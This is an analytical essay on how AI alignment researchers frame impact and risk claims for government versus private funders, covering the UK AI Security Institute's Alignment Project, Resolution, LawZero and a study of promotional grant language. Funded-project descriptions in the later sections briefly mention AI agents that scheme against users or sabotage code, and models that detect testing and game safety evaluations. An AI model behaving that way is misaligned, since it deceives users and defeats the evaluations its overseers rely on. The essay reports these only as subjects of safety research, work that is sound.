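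As Resolution describes the terms, the extra $52 million depends on inputs rather than on a theorem, a paper or a working prototype. A team that discovers its favourite theorem is false loses nothing by reporting it, which removes the main difficulty that milestones create for theorists. But an organisation can hire 60 excellent people and still produce nothing useful. Resolution expects to raise more money once it has shown some success, so its results will matter to future funders.

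The table compares what these people, or the institute they worked for, wrote in each setting.

| | In government, 2025 | At Resolution, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | "risks to our collective security"; Irving warned of systems beyond human control | developers may build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it |
| Time horizon | none in the application guidance | superintelligence possible in the next few years; two or three years to influence how developers work |
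| Odds of success | no field on the first form; serious gaps admitted in the safety case sketch | every line of research could fail |
| Intended user | industry or regulators | AI developers, and a wider audience if the news is bad |

In its two posts, Resolution describes much the same danger as the ministers do, but leaves out their promises about public trust and jobs. It also uses plainer language. When announcing its grant, Resolution writes that superintelligence might arrive within a few years and adds, "This is bad!"

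The time horizon has changed most, because Resolution's whole case depends on a short one. If superintelligence is a few years away and separate groups share ideas every six months, they will do so only a handful of times before it arrives. On this view, it is better to put the researchers in one organisation and use AI to speed up their work. Someone who expected superintelligence to take 30 more years would find this much less convincing, and might prefer to spread $160 million over many small teams.

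Resolution hopes that success in any one of its lines of research will give people stronger grounds for confidence before they train a superintelligence. It knows of no single approach that is very likely to work, and it isn't confident that AI can speed up research soon enough. Part of its plan is to prove "asymptotic guarantees", theorems showing that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low as training time and data increase. The founders hope to prove these under simplifying assumptions, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They don't expect to prove them for neural networks, the kind of system companies build.

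An applicant to the Alignment Project could have written all this, but a reviewer looking for clear outcomes in several hundred short forms might not have liked "all of which could fail". The founders were just as honest in government, where Pfau and Irving admitted the gaps in their safety case sketch. They now make the same admission in a public appeal for money.

Resolution also promises something it can deliver whether or not alignment turns out to be possible. It will use the grant to make progress, "or to find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard". The theorist's second plan also allowed for either outcome, since a counterexample would have counted as a result.

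The founders' account of who will use the work has changed a little. Resolution mainly wants to change how AI developers train their models, which it believes no non-profit theory group has yet done for the largest systems. If the research finds only obstacles, the founders want to be free to say so loudly, which is one reason they give for not joining an AI company. They don't explain who would have to listen or what those people should then do, an omission that would have left a gap in the pathway to impact on AISI's form.

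### Why this is weak evidence

The documents don't show that the researchers said what they really thought once they no longer had to satisfy a government.

The founders helped write the questions at AISI and were among those answering them at Resolution. AISI's guidance set out, on behalf of a department and a coalition of funders, what the institute wanted other people to claim. Civil servants can't use an official document like that to share their personal fears, but the founders of a non-profit can speak for themselves. Resolution's posts are also announcements rather than grant applications. They are meant to attract staff and supporters, who may like boldness more than a funder does.

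The two competitions also drew very different applicants. More than 800 applicants, many of them strangers to AISI, competed for at most £1 million each. Resolution asked for over a hundred times that limit, and its leader helped to establish the main technique that companies now use to align their models. A funder who has known such a person's work for years doesn't need 500 words on why the problem matters. The contrast between the applicants could explain most of the difference in what they had to write, and it would have had the same effect if both funders had been private.

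AI also changed in between. Resolution points to the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and AI's part in settling a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. The same people might have written about short horizons in 2026 even if they had stayed in government.

Resolution may provide a better test, because its base grant includes a small budget for funding alignment research elsewhere. If it invites applications for that money, people who once helped run a government competition will be spending private money and choosing their own application questions, without the Cabinet Office's rules. If they still ask for a pathway to impact, they probably think it is useful. Dropping it would suggest they had asked for it mainly because they were in government, although a small fund can also manage with simpler forms than a large one.

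### House views and reputations

Private funders prefer applicants whose work makes sense given the funders' beliefs about the future. Astralis Foundation opens its call by stating that AI systems able to automate AI research will probably exist within a decade, and possibly much sooner. It names human extinction among the possible results. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira (2026), one of that year's Recommenders for SFF, puts reducing the risk of extinction from AI first among Tallinn's priorities and says that what gets funded "all comes down to" those priorities.

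SFF leaves some room for disagreement. Its 2026 round had two smaller tracks for work that uses AI to strengthen freedom or to empower people with little power. Each had its own three Recommenders and $2 million to $4 million, but the main track had $10 million to $20 million.

AISI's Systemic grants would have been a very good fit for a researcher who thinks that highly capable AI is 40 years away and that unreliable chatbots in hospitals matter more for now. At most of the private funders described here, she would have to argue against the funder's view, hide her own, or apply elsewhere. She may be tempted to shift her claims towards what the funder already believes by writing as though she feared a catastrophe, just as people who do fear one may leave it out of a government form.

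Applicants who share a funder's house view can skip explaining it, and others can find out that they don't fit before wasting a month on a proposal. It is also reasonable for donors to back what they believe in, since it is their money. But funders who share a view can all be wrong at once. If most private funders expect transformative AI within ten years and it takes 40, they will have neglected slower research that would have had time to succeed.

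Reputation is the other worry. The Survival and Flourishing Fund let charities add up to three links that its advisers would find "legibly impressive". Coefficient Giving also puts considerable effort into finding projects itself. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for a research fellowship, says that the foundation's technical safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025 and that fellows might help found new organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, explains that the foundation is moving staff away from that open call so they can look for important gaps themselves.

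Funders that seek out grantees tend to start with people they have heard of. Granted AI, a commercial directory of grants, reports that Coefficient Giving has funded 1% to 2% of unsolicited proposals, which appears to be the foundation's own estimate. That figure may cover every cause the foundation supports, from global health to AI, and it doesn't describe the odds in an open call. Still, about 7% of applicants to the Alignment Project, which was open to anyone eligible, won funding.

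Short forms make reputation more important, because reviewers with less to read rely more on what they already know about the applicant. Suppose a reviewer thinks a famous team has a 70% chance of being capable of its project and an unknown team has a 30% chance, and both send good applications. A capable team is only slightly more likely than an incapable one to write a good 300-word summary, say 1.2 times as likely, but three times as likely to write a good detailed plan.

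| | Before reading | After a good summary | After a good detailed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous team | 70% | 74% | 88% |
| Unknown team | 30% | 34% | 56% |

A reviewer who funds only teams that are more likely than not to be capable will fund a famous team whatever it submits, but an unknown team needs a detailed plan to persuade them. The long government form that theorists resent may therefore give some of them their best chance of funding, if reviewers have time to read it.

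Governments also rely on reputation, and AISI scored each team's track record. But some private funders welcome beginners. Open Philanthropy encouraged applications from people who had barely thought about its topics and from graduate students who needed more computing power, and the Long-Term Future Fund often supports people who are changing careers. Most of these grants are small enough that a funder can afford to lose the money. Reputation probably matters most for the largest grants. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire researchers who need substantial mentoring, and its founders worry that competing for experienced staff may reduce opportunities for everyone else.

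Long forms also take up time, mostly that of applicants who are rejected. If each of the Alignment Project's 800 applicants had spent 20 hours on the first form, they would have used 16,000 hours in total, or about nine years of one person's work, nearly all of it on rejected proposals. At an hour each, the total would be under six months. Open Philanthropy's two stages are a sensible compromise, since most applicants write only 300 words and the rest get a chance to add detail. But an unknown team reaches the second stage only if a reviewer sees promise in those first 300 words.

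## Funds shared by governments, charities and companies

Applicants to the Alignment Project fill in a government form, but part of the money is private. Sixteen organisations back the fund, including several companies whose AI systems the research is meant to make safer. An applicant who answers the AI Security Institute's (AISI) questions may receive money from a charity, a foreign government or OpenAI, so the fund can't be classed simply as public or private.

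### Who pays

UK AISI lists the backers but doesn't sort them by type or say how much each contributed. Some would fit in more than one row of the table below. Microsoft, for example, both develops AI and sells computing power.

| Type | Members | Published sums |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and public agencies | AISI, UKRI and ARIA in Britain; the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which pays through the non-profit CIFAR; Australia's AI Safety Institute | C$1 million from Canada |
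| Charities and philanthropic funds | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | none in the British announcements |
| AI developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | about £5.6 million from OpenAI |
| Cloud providers | Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft | up to £5 million in computing credits from AWS |
| Venture investors | Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | none in the British announcements |

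OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the £27 million total. The British announcements don't give the UK government's share, so they don't show whether the fund is mostly public. It is also unclear whether the £27 million includes the AWS credits.

Canada's money was only for Canadian research, according to Davidson (2025) in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported that four projects each received C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The Government of Canada (2025) valued the original £15.9 million fund at C$29 million. At that rate, each grant is worth about £90,000, a fifth of the fund's average award.

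All four teams received the same amount, although their fields range from game theory to physics, so CIFAR probably set the figure itself rather than basing it on each team's budget. C$1 million would fund a second year for only two of them. A mathematician in Toronto and one in Leeds could therefore fill in the same form and receive very different offers.

### One application, several funders

Applicants sent a single form through the government's funding portal and agreed that partners of the AI Security Institute (AISI) could process its contents. AISI and its partners reserved the right to remove anyone who failed their background checks. The application guidance contains no promise to keep unpublished research ideas from particular partners, which might worry a start-up whose form could reach a much larger AI company.

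At the second stage, each funder could score the full proposals by its own criteria, alongside the panel that judged them for AISI. The guidance doesn't give those criteria or explain what happened when a funder disagreed with the panel. By contrast, the National Science Foundation alone chose the winners in the American safety programme that used Open Philanthropy's money.

If the other funders scored applications only at the second stage, AISI's reviewers alone decided whom to reject at the first stage, where most rejections happened.

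### The route for companies

Universities and non-profits normally receive grants, while a company may get an investment in exchange for a share of the business. The AI Security Institute told applicants that only some funders accept companies, which may face extra checks. According to Schmidt Sciences (2025), the venture investment is for commercial projects that help businesses adopt AI safety tools and practices.

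*Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, a forum post, listed funding of $100,000 for the earliest-stage companies and up to $1–2 million for others. It also named Google DeepMind as a collaborator, but the official lists of backers don't include it. Sydney Levine, a Google DeepMind researcher, is on the fund's advisory board, which may explain the confusion.

If a start-up builds a monitor that catches sabotage by AI coding agents, a grant reviewer wants to know whether the monitor makes AI safer, but an investor also has to believe that customers will pay for it. Sales are better evidence of use than most pathways to impact, because a company that pays for a monitor probably runs it. But customers may prefer a monitor that rarely interrupts their agents, even if it misses more sabotage. The complexity theorist from earlier sections has no product to sell, because anyone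 can use a published theorem for free.

Companies also face a limit on public subsidies. The AI Security Institute told applicants that an "enterprise" must not have received more than £315,000 in grants covered by British subsidy law over the last three financial years. An enterprise is an organisation that offers goods or services on a market. Universities and non-profits are generally exempt, but a research body that sells AI models might not be.

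AISI doesn't say in its answers whether the new grant counts towards the limit. If it does, a company that has never had a public grant could still be limited to less than a third of the fund's usual £1 million maximum. Private investment presumably doesn't count as a public subsidy, which may be one reason to send companies to investors instead.

### Different terms for the same research

A grantee's rights depend partly on who pays. UK AISI's *How to apply* says that AISI's department uses a standard, non-negotiable agreement for the projects it funds, but that other funders may set different terms.

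| | Grant from AISI's department | Grant from another funder | Venture investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | standard | may differ | standard venture terms, with a share of the company in return |
| Publishing results | usual grant reporting rules; any restrictions depend on the project | depends on the funder and the project | possible extra limits on commercial or sensitive information |
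| Commercial use | depends on the project | depends on the funder and the project | depends on the investor and the project |
| £315,000 limit | applies to enterprises | probably matters only if the money is public | probably doesn't apply |

One applicant asked about publication restrictions because there seemed to be "multiple funders in the background". The AI Security Institute replied that the restrictions would vary, and told other applicants to check with their funder before releasing results. This affects impact claims because publication is the easiest route to impact for a theorist to promise. An applicant who promised in September 2025 to publish proofs did not yet know which funder's terms would apply.

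The Alignment Project also has a free licence to use grantees' intellectual property. It can pass that licence on to others, but AISI doesn't explain in its answers whether they include the AI developers in the coalition. A start-up planning to sell its method to OpenAI wouldn't want OpenAI to use it for free, though a university might be delighted, since that would be the impact it had hoped for.

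### OpenAI's money

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's contribution as a $7.5 million grant, which Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer. OpenAI says the grant doesn't influence the selection process and only lets the fund support more projects that reviewers have already vetted. At the average award of around £450,000, the grant would pay for about 12 projects, so without it the fund might have supported 48 of the 101 shortlisted teams instead of 60.

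The published dates fit OpenAI's account. The AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to notify applicants by 19 November 2025 and announced OpenAI as a new partner in February 2026, together with Microsoft and four others. But the announcements don't give the date OpenAI agreed to contribute, and AISI may have made its final decisions later than planned.

OpenAI's reasons for giving should appeal to theorists. The company argues that AI developers are well placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, but have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research. It also wants outsiders to do work that would matter even if today's main methods don't scale to more capable systems.

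An example with invented numbers shows why a developer might pay for research that most of its own staff would never use. Suppose there is a 60% chance that today's methods will scale, and that the companies will make them work if they do. More research on those methods would then add almost nothing to the overall chance of success. An independent approach with a 10% chance of working if today's methods fail would raise it from 60% to 64%.

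A theorist can make this case much more easily than one about the current needs of industry. However, OpenAI published it five months after the first forms were due, and OpenAI's money went to projects chosen under AISI's criteria, which covered those needs.

### Could a developer influence the fund anyway?

In Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud provider Civo, welcomes the investment but warns against depending on foreign technology companies that have "undue influence" over how Britain governs its data. Civo competes with AWS and Microsoft, so Boost has a commercial interest in the argument. His objection is about who owns the computers and data, and it doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement about how AISI chose the winners.

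That statement doesn't rule out other kinds of influence. AISI tests advanced AI models for the government, and OpenAI, which makes such models, is now paying for about a fifth of AISI's largest grant programme. If AISI wants OpenAI to contribute again, it has a reason to avoid upsetting the company. The incentive is probably weak, because OpenAI's £5.6 million is less than 5% of the extra £120 million that the Treasury promised AISI in October 2026.

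Grantees may feel this pressure more strongly. A team that finds a serious fault in one of OpenAI's models might hesitate to publicise it if its members hope for another grant or a job at OpenAI. AISI could reduce the pressure by not telling OpenAI which projects its money supports.

The advisory board has its own conflicts of interest. Transformer notes that Zico Kolter, an adviser to the fund, is on OpenAI's board. He was advising the fund from its launch, months before OpenAI joined, so he didn't get the role because of the company's grant. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, has a non-profit, LawZero, that won one of the fund's grants. UK AISI says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, and nothing in the announcements suggests that either man helped choose the winners. AISI also told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage.

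AISI could do more to test OpenAI's claim by publishing how the panel ranked the shortlisted proposals before OpenAI's money arrived. If the extra dozen or so winners were the next on that list, the claim would be hard to dispute.

It also seems fair for AI developers to pay for some of this research, since they profit from the systems whose risks it is meant to reduce. Refusing their money would have left about 12 more vetted projects without funding from this source.

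### Writing for readers you can't identify

In 2025, applicants knew the names of AISI's first partners but not how those partners would score proposals. The best clues were the quotes in the UK government's launch announcement.

| Funder | What its representative emphasised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | understanding how AI systems work |
| ARIA | mathematically rigorous assurance |
| AWS | experiments and stress tests that use its computing credits |
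| Canada's government | the country's economic future, and reliable AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | creativity and people from other fields |
| Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UKRI | connecting basic science to practical problems |

The complexity theorist could appeal to ARIA and Schmidt Sciences without changing her plan, but she would need to add an experiment to make much use of AWS's credits. The funders would be strict about different things, so writing for the strictest one might not satisfy the others. An investor would care most about customers, while ARIA might care more about the quality of the proof.

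She could instead write mainly for one funder, stay general, or promise something to each. The best choice depends partly on whether one funder's approval is enough. Suppose her proposal has passed AISI's criteria and three other funders then decide independently, with these invented chances of a yes:

| Approach | Chance with each funder | If one yes is enough | If all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
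| Write mainly for one funder | 70%, 10%, 10% | 76% | under 1% |
| Stay general | 30% each | 66% | 3% |
| Promise something to each | 50% each | 88% | 13% |

Promising something to every funder wins under both rules, but it leaves her with three promises to keep. If she has an 80% chance of keeping each one, she has only a 51% chance of keeping all three, and AISI checks the final report against what she agreed to do. The extra promises also take up space in the proposal and may make it less convincing. If she needed only one funder to say yes, and the extra promises cut her chance with each from 50% to below about 38%, she would do better to write for one funder.

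Every proposal must meet all of UK AISI's own criteria, even if another funder supports it. Under the version of the criteria in AISI's online instructions, outputs need to contribute to only one of practical applications, policy recommendations or safer AI development, which favours focused proposals.

AISI says it has no preference between immediate and long-term impact, which gives applicants one less reason to promise both, although other funders may have a preference. The safest approach was probably to write a specific proposal for AISI and mention another funder's interests only where the planned work already served them. A general proposal seems the worst choice, because its feasibility and actionability are harder to assess.

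Only the applicants could say whether they reasoned this way. Many may not have noticed that other funders could score their proposals, or may have ignored it. Researchers could ask applicants which readers they had in mind and whether they added any deliverable for a particular funder. They should ask rejected applicants as well as winners, because a strategy that was common among winners may have been just as common among the rest.

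## What funded projects say they will achieve

Alignment applicants rarely publish their proposals, but short descriptions of some winning projects are public. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the 60 Alignment Project awards, it described three of them and linked to a list of all the winners. Several universities and institutes also announced their own awards. Most of these descriptions give some account of what the project is for.

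### Seven Alignment Project awards

The table below covers seven of the 60 awards. Three are AISI's examples, and the winners' institutions announced the other four. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen published a full page on its project. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's Management Science and Engineering department (MS&E), has one sentence on each of two theoretical projects. *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE), gives only the project's title.

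The last column gives the furthest step described for each project: a product, use by other researchers, use by AI developers, use by policymakers, or a lower risk of catastrophe.

| Project and leaders | Field | Who described it | What the team will produce | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | AI design | AISI | a system that judges its sources and checks its own hypotheses | lower risk from superintelligent systems |
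| Mechanism and information design (Bergemann and Morris) | economics | AISI | a framework for balancing capability and safety | use by policymakers and developers |
| Precision optimisation (Silverstein and Ganguli) | learning theory | AISI | tests of a more predictable training method | use by developers, implied by a long-term goal of safer models |
| Test awareness (Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping) | machine learning | ELLIS Institute | benchmarks, datasets and code | use by other researchers |
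| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment (Van Roy) | theory | Stanford MS&E | a mathematical model | a product |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Duchi, Van Roy and Johari) | learning theory | Stanford MS&E | findings about the data that AI agents need | a product |
| Designing Human-AI Interactions (Smolin and Dworczak) | economics | TSE | not stated | none |

Seven projects are too few to estimate how common each kind of claim is among the 60, and they aren't a random sample. AISI picked its examples to show the variety of the portfolio, and some institutions are more eager than others to announce a grant.

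AISI claims more in all three of its summaries than the winners' institutions do in their four. This is partly because AISI's summaries are longer, at about 160 words each, which is enough to describe the method and explain why it matters. AISI also had to justify the awards to the public, so its summaries may contain claims that the researchers never made.

According to Stanford MS&E, Ben Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned AI system "that poses catastrophic risk". That phrase is the most alarming in the seven project descriptions, but the department doesn't claim that his model will make such a catastrophe less likely, so the table counts the project as a product.

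Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris's project has a clearer audience. The AI Security Institute writes in its summary that the work aims to give policymakers and developers "principled tools" for governing AI. The project models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to users' preferences over time. It also studies "memory design", since developers can build AI systems to remember or deliberately forget. In a hypothetical negotiation, an AI could start each meeting with no memory of the last one, which a human can't do, and people might tell it more as a result. Providing tools is a more modest aim than getting policymakers and developers to use them, and the summary doesn't name a regulator or company that wants them.

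In the summary of their work on optimisers, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli firmly promise only to run tests. One is whether a change to the attention blocks (the parts of a language model that weigh up which earlier words matter) speeds up training. Steering models towards safer outcomes is only a "long-term goal", so the team could run every promised test and still find that the method doesn't help. If the method does speed up training, developers will have a reason to adopt it that is unrelated to safety. That improves the project's pathway to impact, but it could also speed up AI development in general.

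The ELLIS Institute team studies test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. This ability can make safety tests misleading. The grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years. They will release benchmarks, methods for probing models, code for steering them, and recipes for training "model organisms", which are models given a deliberate flaw for study. Other researchers already run tests like these and could download the code the day it is released, so this is the most believable claim about users among the seven.

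The same page also contains a much bolder claim, that six research areas prioritized by the Alignment Project "can ensure that AI systems will not game" their evaluations. No two-year project could promise that, but the claim is about the research areas, not the team's own work. The page also closely paraphrases the two questions in AISI's call for applications. The institute published the page ten days before AISI announced the winners, so the wording probably came from the call. The institute may have used AISI's language because it agreed with it, because doing so helped in the application, or because that was the easiest way to explain the grant to the public.

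### Twenty Systemic grants

For the Systemic grants, the AI Security Institute published the leaders, institutions and titles of all 20 projects, and grouped the work under seven themes. It didn't describe individual projects, so the counts here cover only their titles. Three titles refer to countering or mitigating a risk: public disorder caused by disinformation, systemic risks in the workplace, and the loss of privacy when AI works out where somebody took a photograph. Most of the others name a subject or a product, such as a framework for running AI models confidentially. None mentions superintelligence or catastrophe, which is unsurprising for a scheme about hospitals, banks and power grids.

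The list of institutions is more informative about impact than the project titles. The research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is one of two organisations leading a project on safe AI in high-hazard environments. Regulators will probably use the findings, since a regulator's own scientists are doing the research. King's College London is working with Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics on the skills people need to build safe machines that combine software with physical parts.

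AISI's own wording became bolder between the call and the awards. The *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) gave the desired outcome as methods, tools and knowledge that "can support" the institute and its partners in safeguarding society. When AISI announced the winners, it used some form of "ensure" four times in its summaries of the seven themes. For example, it hoped better decision theory would ensure that AI systems make safer choices. That is a lot to expect of small seed grants. The applicants had already won when AISI wrote this, so competition for grants can't explain the stronger wording, but funders have their own reasons to make research sound important.

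### What philanthropic funders publish

Philanthropic lists contain even less about individual projects. In 2022 Open Philanthropy funded a set of alignment projects on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. It lists the recipients by research direction, with their institutions, and gives one purpose for all of them, to help people understand and make progress on alignment. Open Philanthropy puts the total at $15.7 million, while Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* dates the awards to April 2022 and gives a total of $16.6 million.

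One recipient was Surya Ganguli, who now shares an Alignment Project grant. Open Philanthropy listed his earlier project under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The foundation could leave out his pathway to impact because it had already decided that interpretability was worth funding, though he may well have explained it in his application.

*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists 11 projects that together received more than $5 million. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and the California Institute of Technology is working on detecting biological threats. The titles of these projects describe products, as many of the Systemic titles do. A list's length and purpose seem to affect what it contains at least as much as whether the money is public.

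Even a short description can include a careful claim. In its summary of a grant for two drugs to treat snakebites, Open Philanthropy writes that "if successful" they would be inexpensive treatments that could reach rural areas. AISI's summaries also contain many hedges, such as "could" and "aims to", but its sentence about LawZero's contribution to aligning superintelligent systems has no condition like "if successful".

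Some research has both government and philanthropic funding. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) credits grants from the Alignment Project and from Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor. (Midtraining is an extra stage of training between a model's initial training and its final adjustments.) If each funder received its own proposal for this work, comparing the proposals would be one of the best available tests of whether government requirements change what researchers promise. The acknowledgement doesn't specify which parts of the work each grant funded, so it's impossible to tell whether either funder could have paid for all of it.

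### LawZero and its different backers

LawZero allows a rougher version of that comparison because it has several funders and has described its work to several audiences. Yoshua Bengio launched the non-profit in June 2025. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) lists Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among donors who gave nearly $30 million in total.

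PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI* quotes LawZero as saying at its launch that it was responding to evidence of dangerous behaviour in today's models, including deception, lying and hacking. Bengio told the Financial Times that he wanted to build AI that was "honest and not deceptive". Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) describes Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents, meaning a system that would check other AI systems instead of acting for itself.

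Two months later the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant, and the emphasis moved to science. LawZero said the money would help it build AI that is safe by design and "capable of improving scientific research". Bengio said the work would address critical safety challenges and "propel scientific discovery". Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, describes the grant's products as new benchmarks and algorithms.

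AISI's February 2026 summary has the most technical detail. LawZero is building a "contextualization" system that tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it. This should help a model separate facts from opinions and make it less likely to copy unwanted behavior from the way people talk online. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. AISI writes that the work "lays essential groundwork for aligning superintelligent systems".

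These accounts are compatible. A system that can judge whether a hypothesis is true might help a biologist choose an experiment, and might also warn a company that its AI agent's plan is dangerous. LawZero seems to describe the same research to every audience and stress the benefit that interests each one most, as nearly any charity would. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because most of the wording comes from LawZero or from journalists. In announcing its role in the Alignment Project, Schmidt Sciences writes only that it has supported Bengio's research on AI safety.

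AISI, a government institute, wrote the sentence about superintelligence. If government forms made researchers hide their worries about extreme risks, the public description of a grant might be about hospitals or public trust in AI instead. But this grant may not be typical, because AISI's own staff work on these risks and Bengio has never hidden his view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on Scientist AI titled *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. An unknown team might be more cautious on a government form than one of the most famous scientists in the field.

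LawZero could also be frank because it depended little on the grant. It had raised over $35 million by August 2025, before the first Alignment Project forms were due. A £1 million grant would have added only about 4% to that, and The Alignment Project awards more than £1 million only in some cases. A small charity that needed the grant to pay its staff would have had more reason to write what it thought AISI wanted to hear.

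### Does promotional language win grants?

Descriptions of winners alone can't show whether bold claims helped them win. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the full text of 16,730 applications, both successful and rejected, to the American public funders NIH and NSF and to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark.

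They measured the percentage of an application's words that appear on a list of 139 promotional words, such as "unique", "revolutionary" and "fundamental". Earlier researchers compiled the list from more than 900,000 funded NIH applications. They included a word if removing it, or replacing it with a more neutral one, would not change the information in the sentence.

Peng and colleagues then estimated how an application's chance of success varied with this percentage. They controlled for the application's length, readability and subject, the amount requested, and the lead researcher's publications and previous grants.

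| | Novo Nordisk Foundation (private) | NIH and NSF (public) |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,520, from 2015 to 2022 | 2,649 to NIH and 561 to NSF, all from one university |
| Share that won funding | 16.8% | 24.0% |
| Median share of promotional words | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Estimated chance of funding at that median | 14.8% | 20.6% |
| Increase in the odds for one more promotional word per 100 | about 46% | about 34% |

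The 34% follows from the published regression coefficient. (One chart's caption gives the public funding rate as 30.6%, but the separate rates for NIH and NSF imply 24.0%.) For a typical application to the Danish foundation, the estimated chance of funding is about 15% with one promotional word per 100 and about 20% with two. Across the range of promotional wording in the foundation's data, the estimated chance rises from 11% to 21%.

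The pattern was similar for public and private funders. The public estimate is slightly smaller and less certain. Its p-value is just under 0.02, so the true increase in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 70%, and the private figure is well within that range. The public applications came from a single leading research university. These results give no reason to think that government reviewers respond more to promotional language than private reviewers do, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

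Brian Uzzi, one of the researchers, argues in Kellogg Insight's *A Little Hype Can Help Scientists Win Grants* that promotional language matters for "actually conveying the merits of good ideas". In the foundation's data, applications with more promotional words also cited more unusual combinations of earlier research. Funded projects with more promotional applications later published in journals with higher average citation rates.

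The study also found no statistically significant link between funding and a proposal's novelty, measured by those same references, which fits less well with this interpretation. If reviewers were rewarding promotional words because the words helped them notice novel ideas, one would expect more novel proposals to win more often. References are only a rough measure of novelty, so this result doesn't rule out the interpretation.

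Peng and colleagues also replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms and used a language model to estimate how positive each version sounded. When they replaced every promotional word, the model rated about nine in ten of the NIH and NSF applications as less positive. But no human reviewer scored the altered applications, and the researchers leave it to future work to test whether the words cause reviewers to approve a proposal.

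Funded applications could use more promotional language because reviewers select strong ideas, even if the language doesn't persuade them. Suppose that 1,000 teams apply, half of them with strong ideas, and that the strong teams write more promotionally, perhaps because they are more confident or have help from a grants office. Reviewers ignore the wording and fund 25% of the strong teams and 10% of the weak ones.

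| | Strong teams | Weak teams | Winners | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional applications | 400 | 100 | 110 | 22% |
| Plain applications | 100 | 400 | 65 | 13% |

Promotional applications do much better, even though their language persuaded nobody. Peng and colleagues reduced the influence of other explanations by controlling for each researcher's record, but they couldn't fully measure the quality of an idea or the help a team received. Adding promotional words to an application might therefore not improve its chances.

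The other research on promotional language doesn't resolve this. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* covers 2,439 applications to NIH and 9,096 to the Danish foundation, all in biomedicine, and examines who uses such language. The two studies use the same list of words, and their foundation applications come from the same years, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

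The Scientist's *Major, Groundbreaking Increase in Hype in Grant Applications* reports that 130 promotional adjectives were, on average, 1,378% more frequent in NIH's archive of funded projects in 2020 than in 1985. Peng and colleagues cite a much smaller increase over the same period, from about 6,000 to 13,000 promotional words per million words in funded NIH applications. Rare words probably explain most of the gap. If one word goes from one use to 40 and another from 1,000 to 2,000, their average increase is 2,000%, but their total use only about doubles. Both figures come from only successful applications, so neither shows whether promotional language helps win funding.

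The word list is also a poor guide to exaggeration in alignment proposals. It includes "innovative", "relevant" and "actionable", three of the four words that AISI used in 2024 to describe a successful Systemic proposal. It also lists "tangible", "interdisciplinary" and "safer". An applicant who answers AISI's questions in AISI's own terms would score as promotional without exaggerating.

AISI's three project summaries show why counting promotional words is a poor way to measure how strong a project's claims are. The summary of Silverstein and Ganguli's optimiser project uses seven of the listed words in about 170, although its claims are cautious. The summary of Bergemann and Morris's project uses four in about 160, but one is "first", which only introduces a list. LawZero's uses one in about 150, "essential", in the sentence about aligning superintelligent systems. To find out whether government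 requirements inflate impact claims, researchers would have to read each proposal and record how strong its claims are and what conditions are attached.
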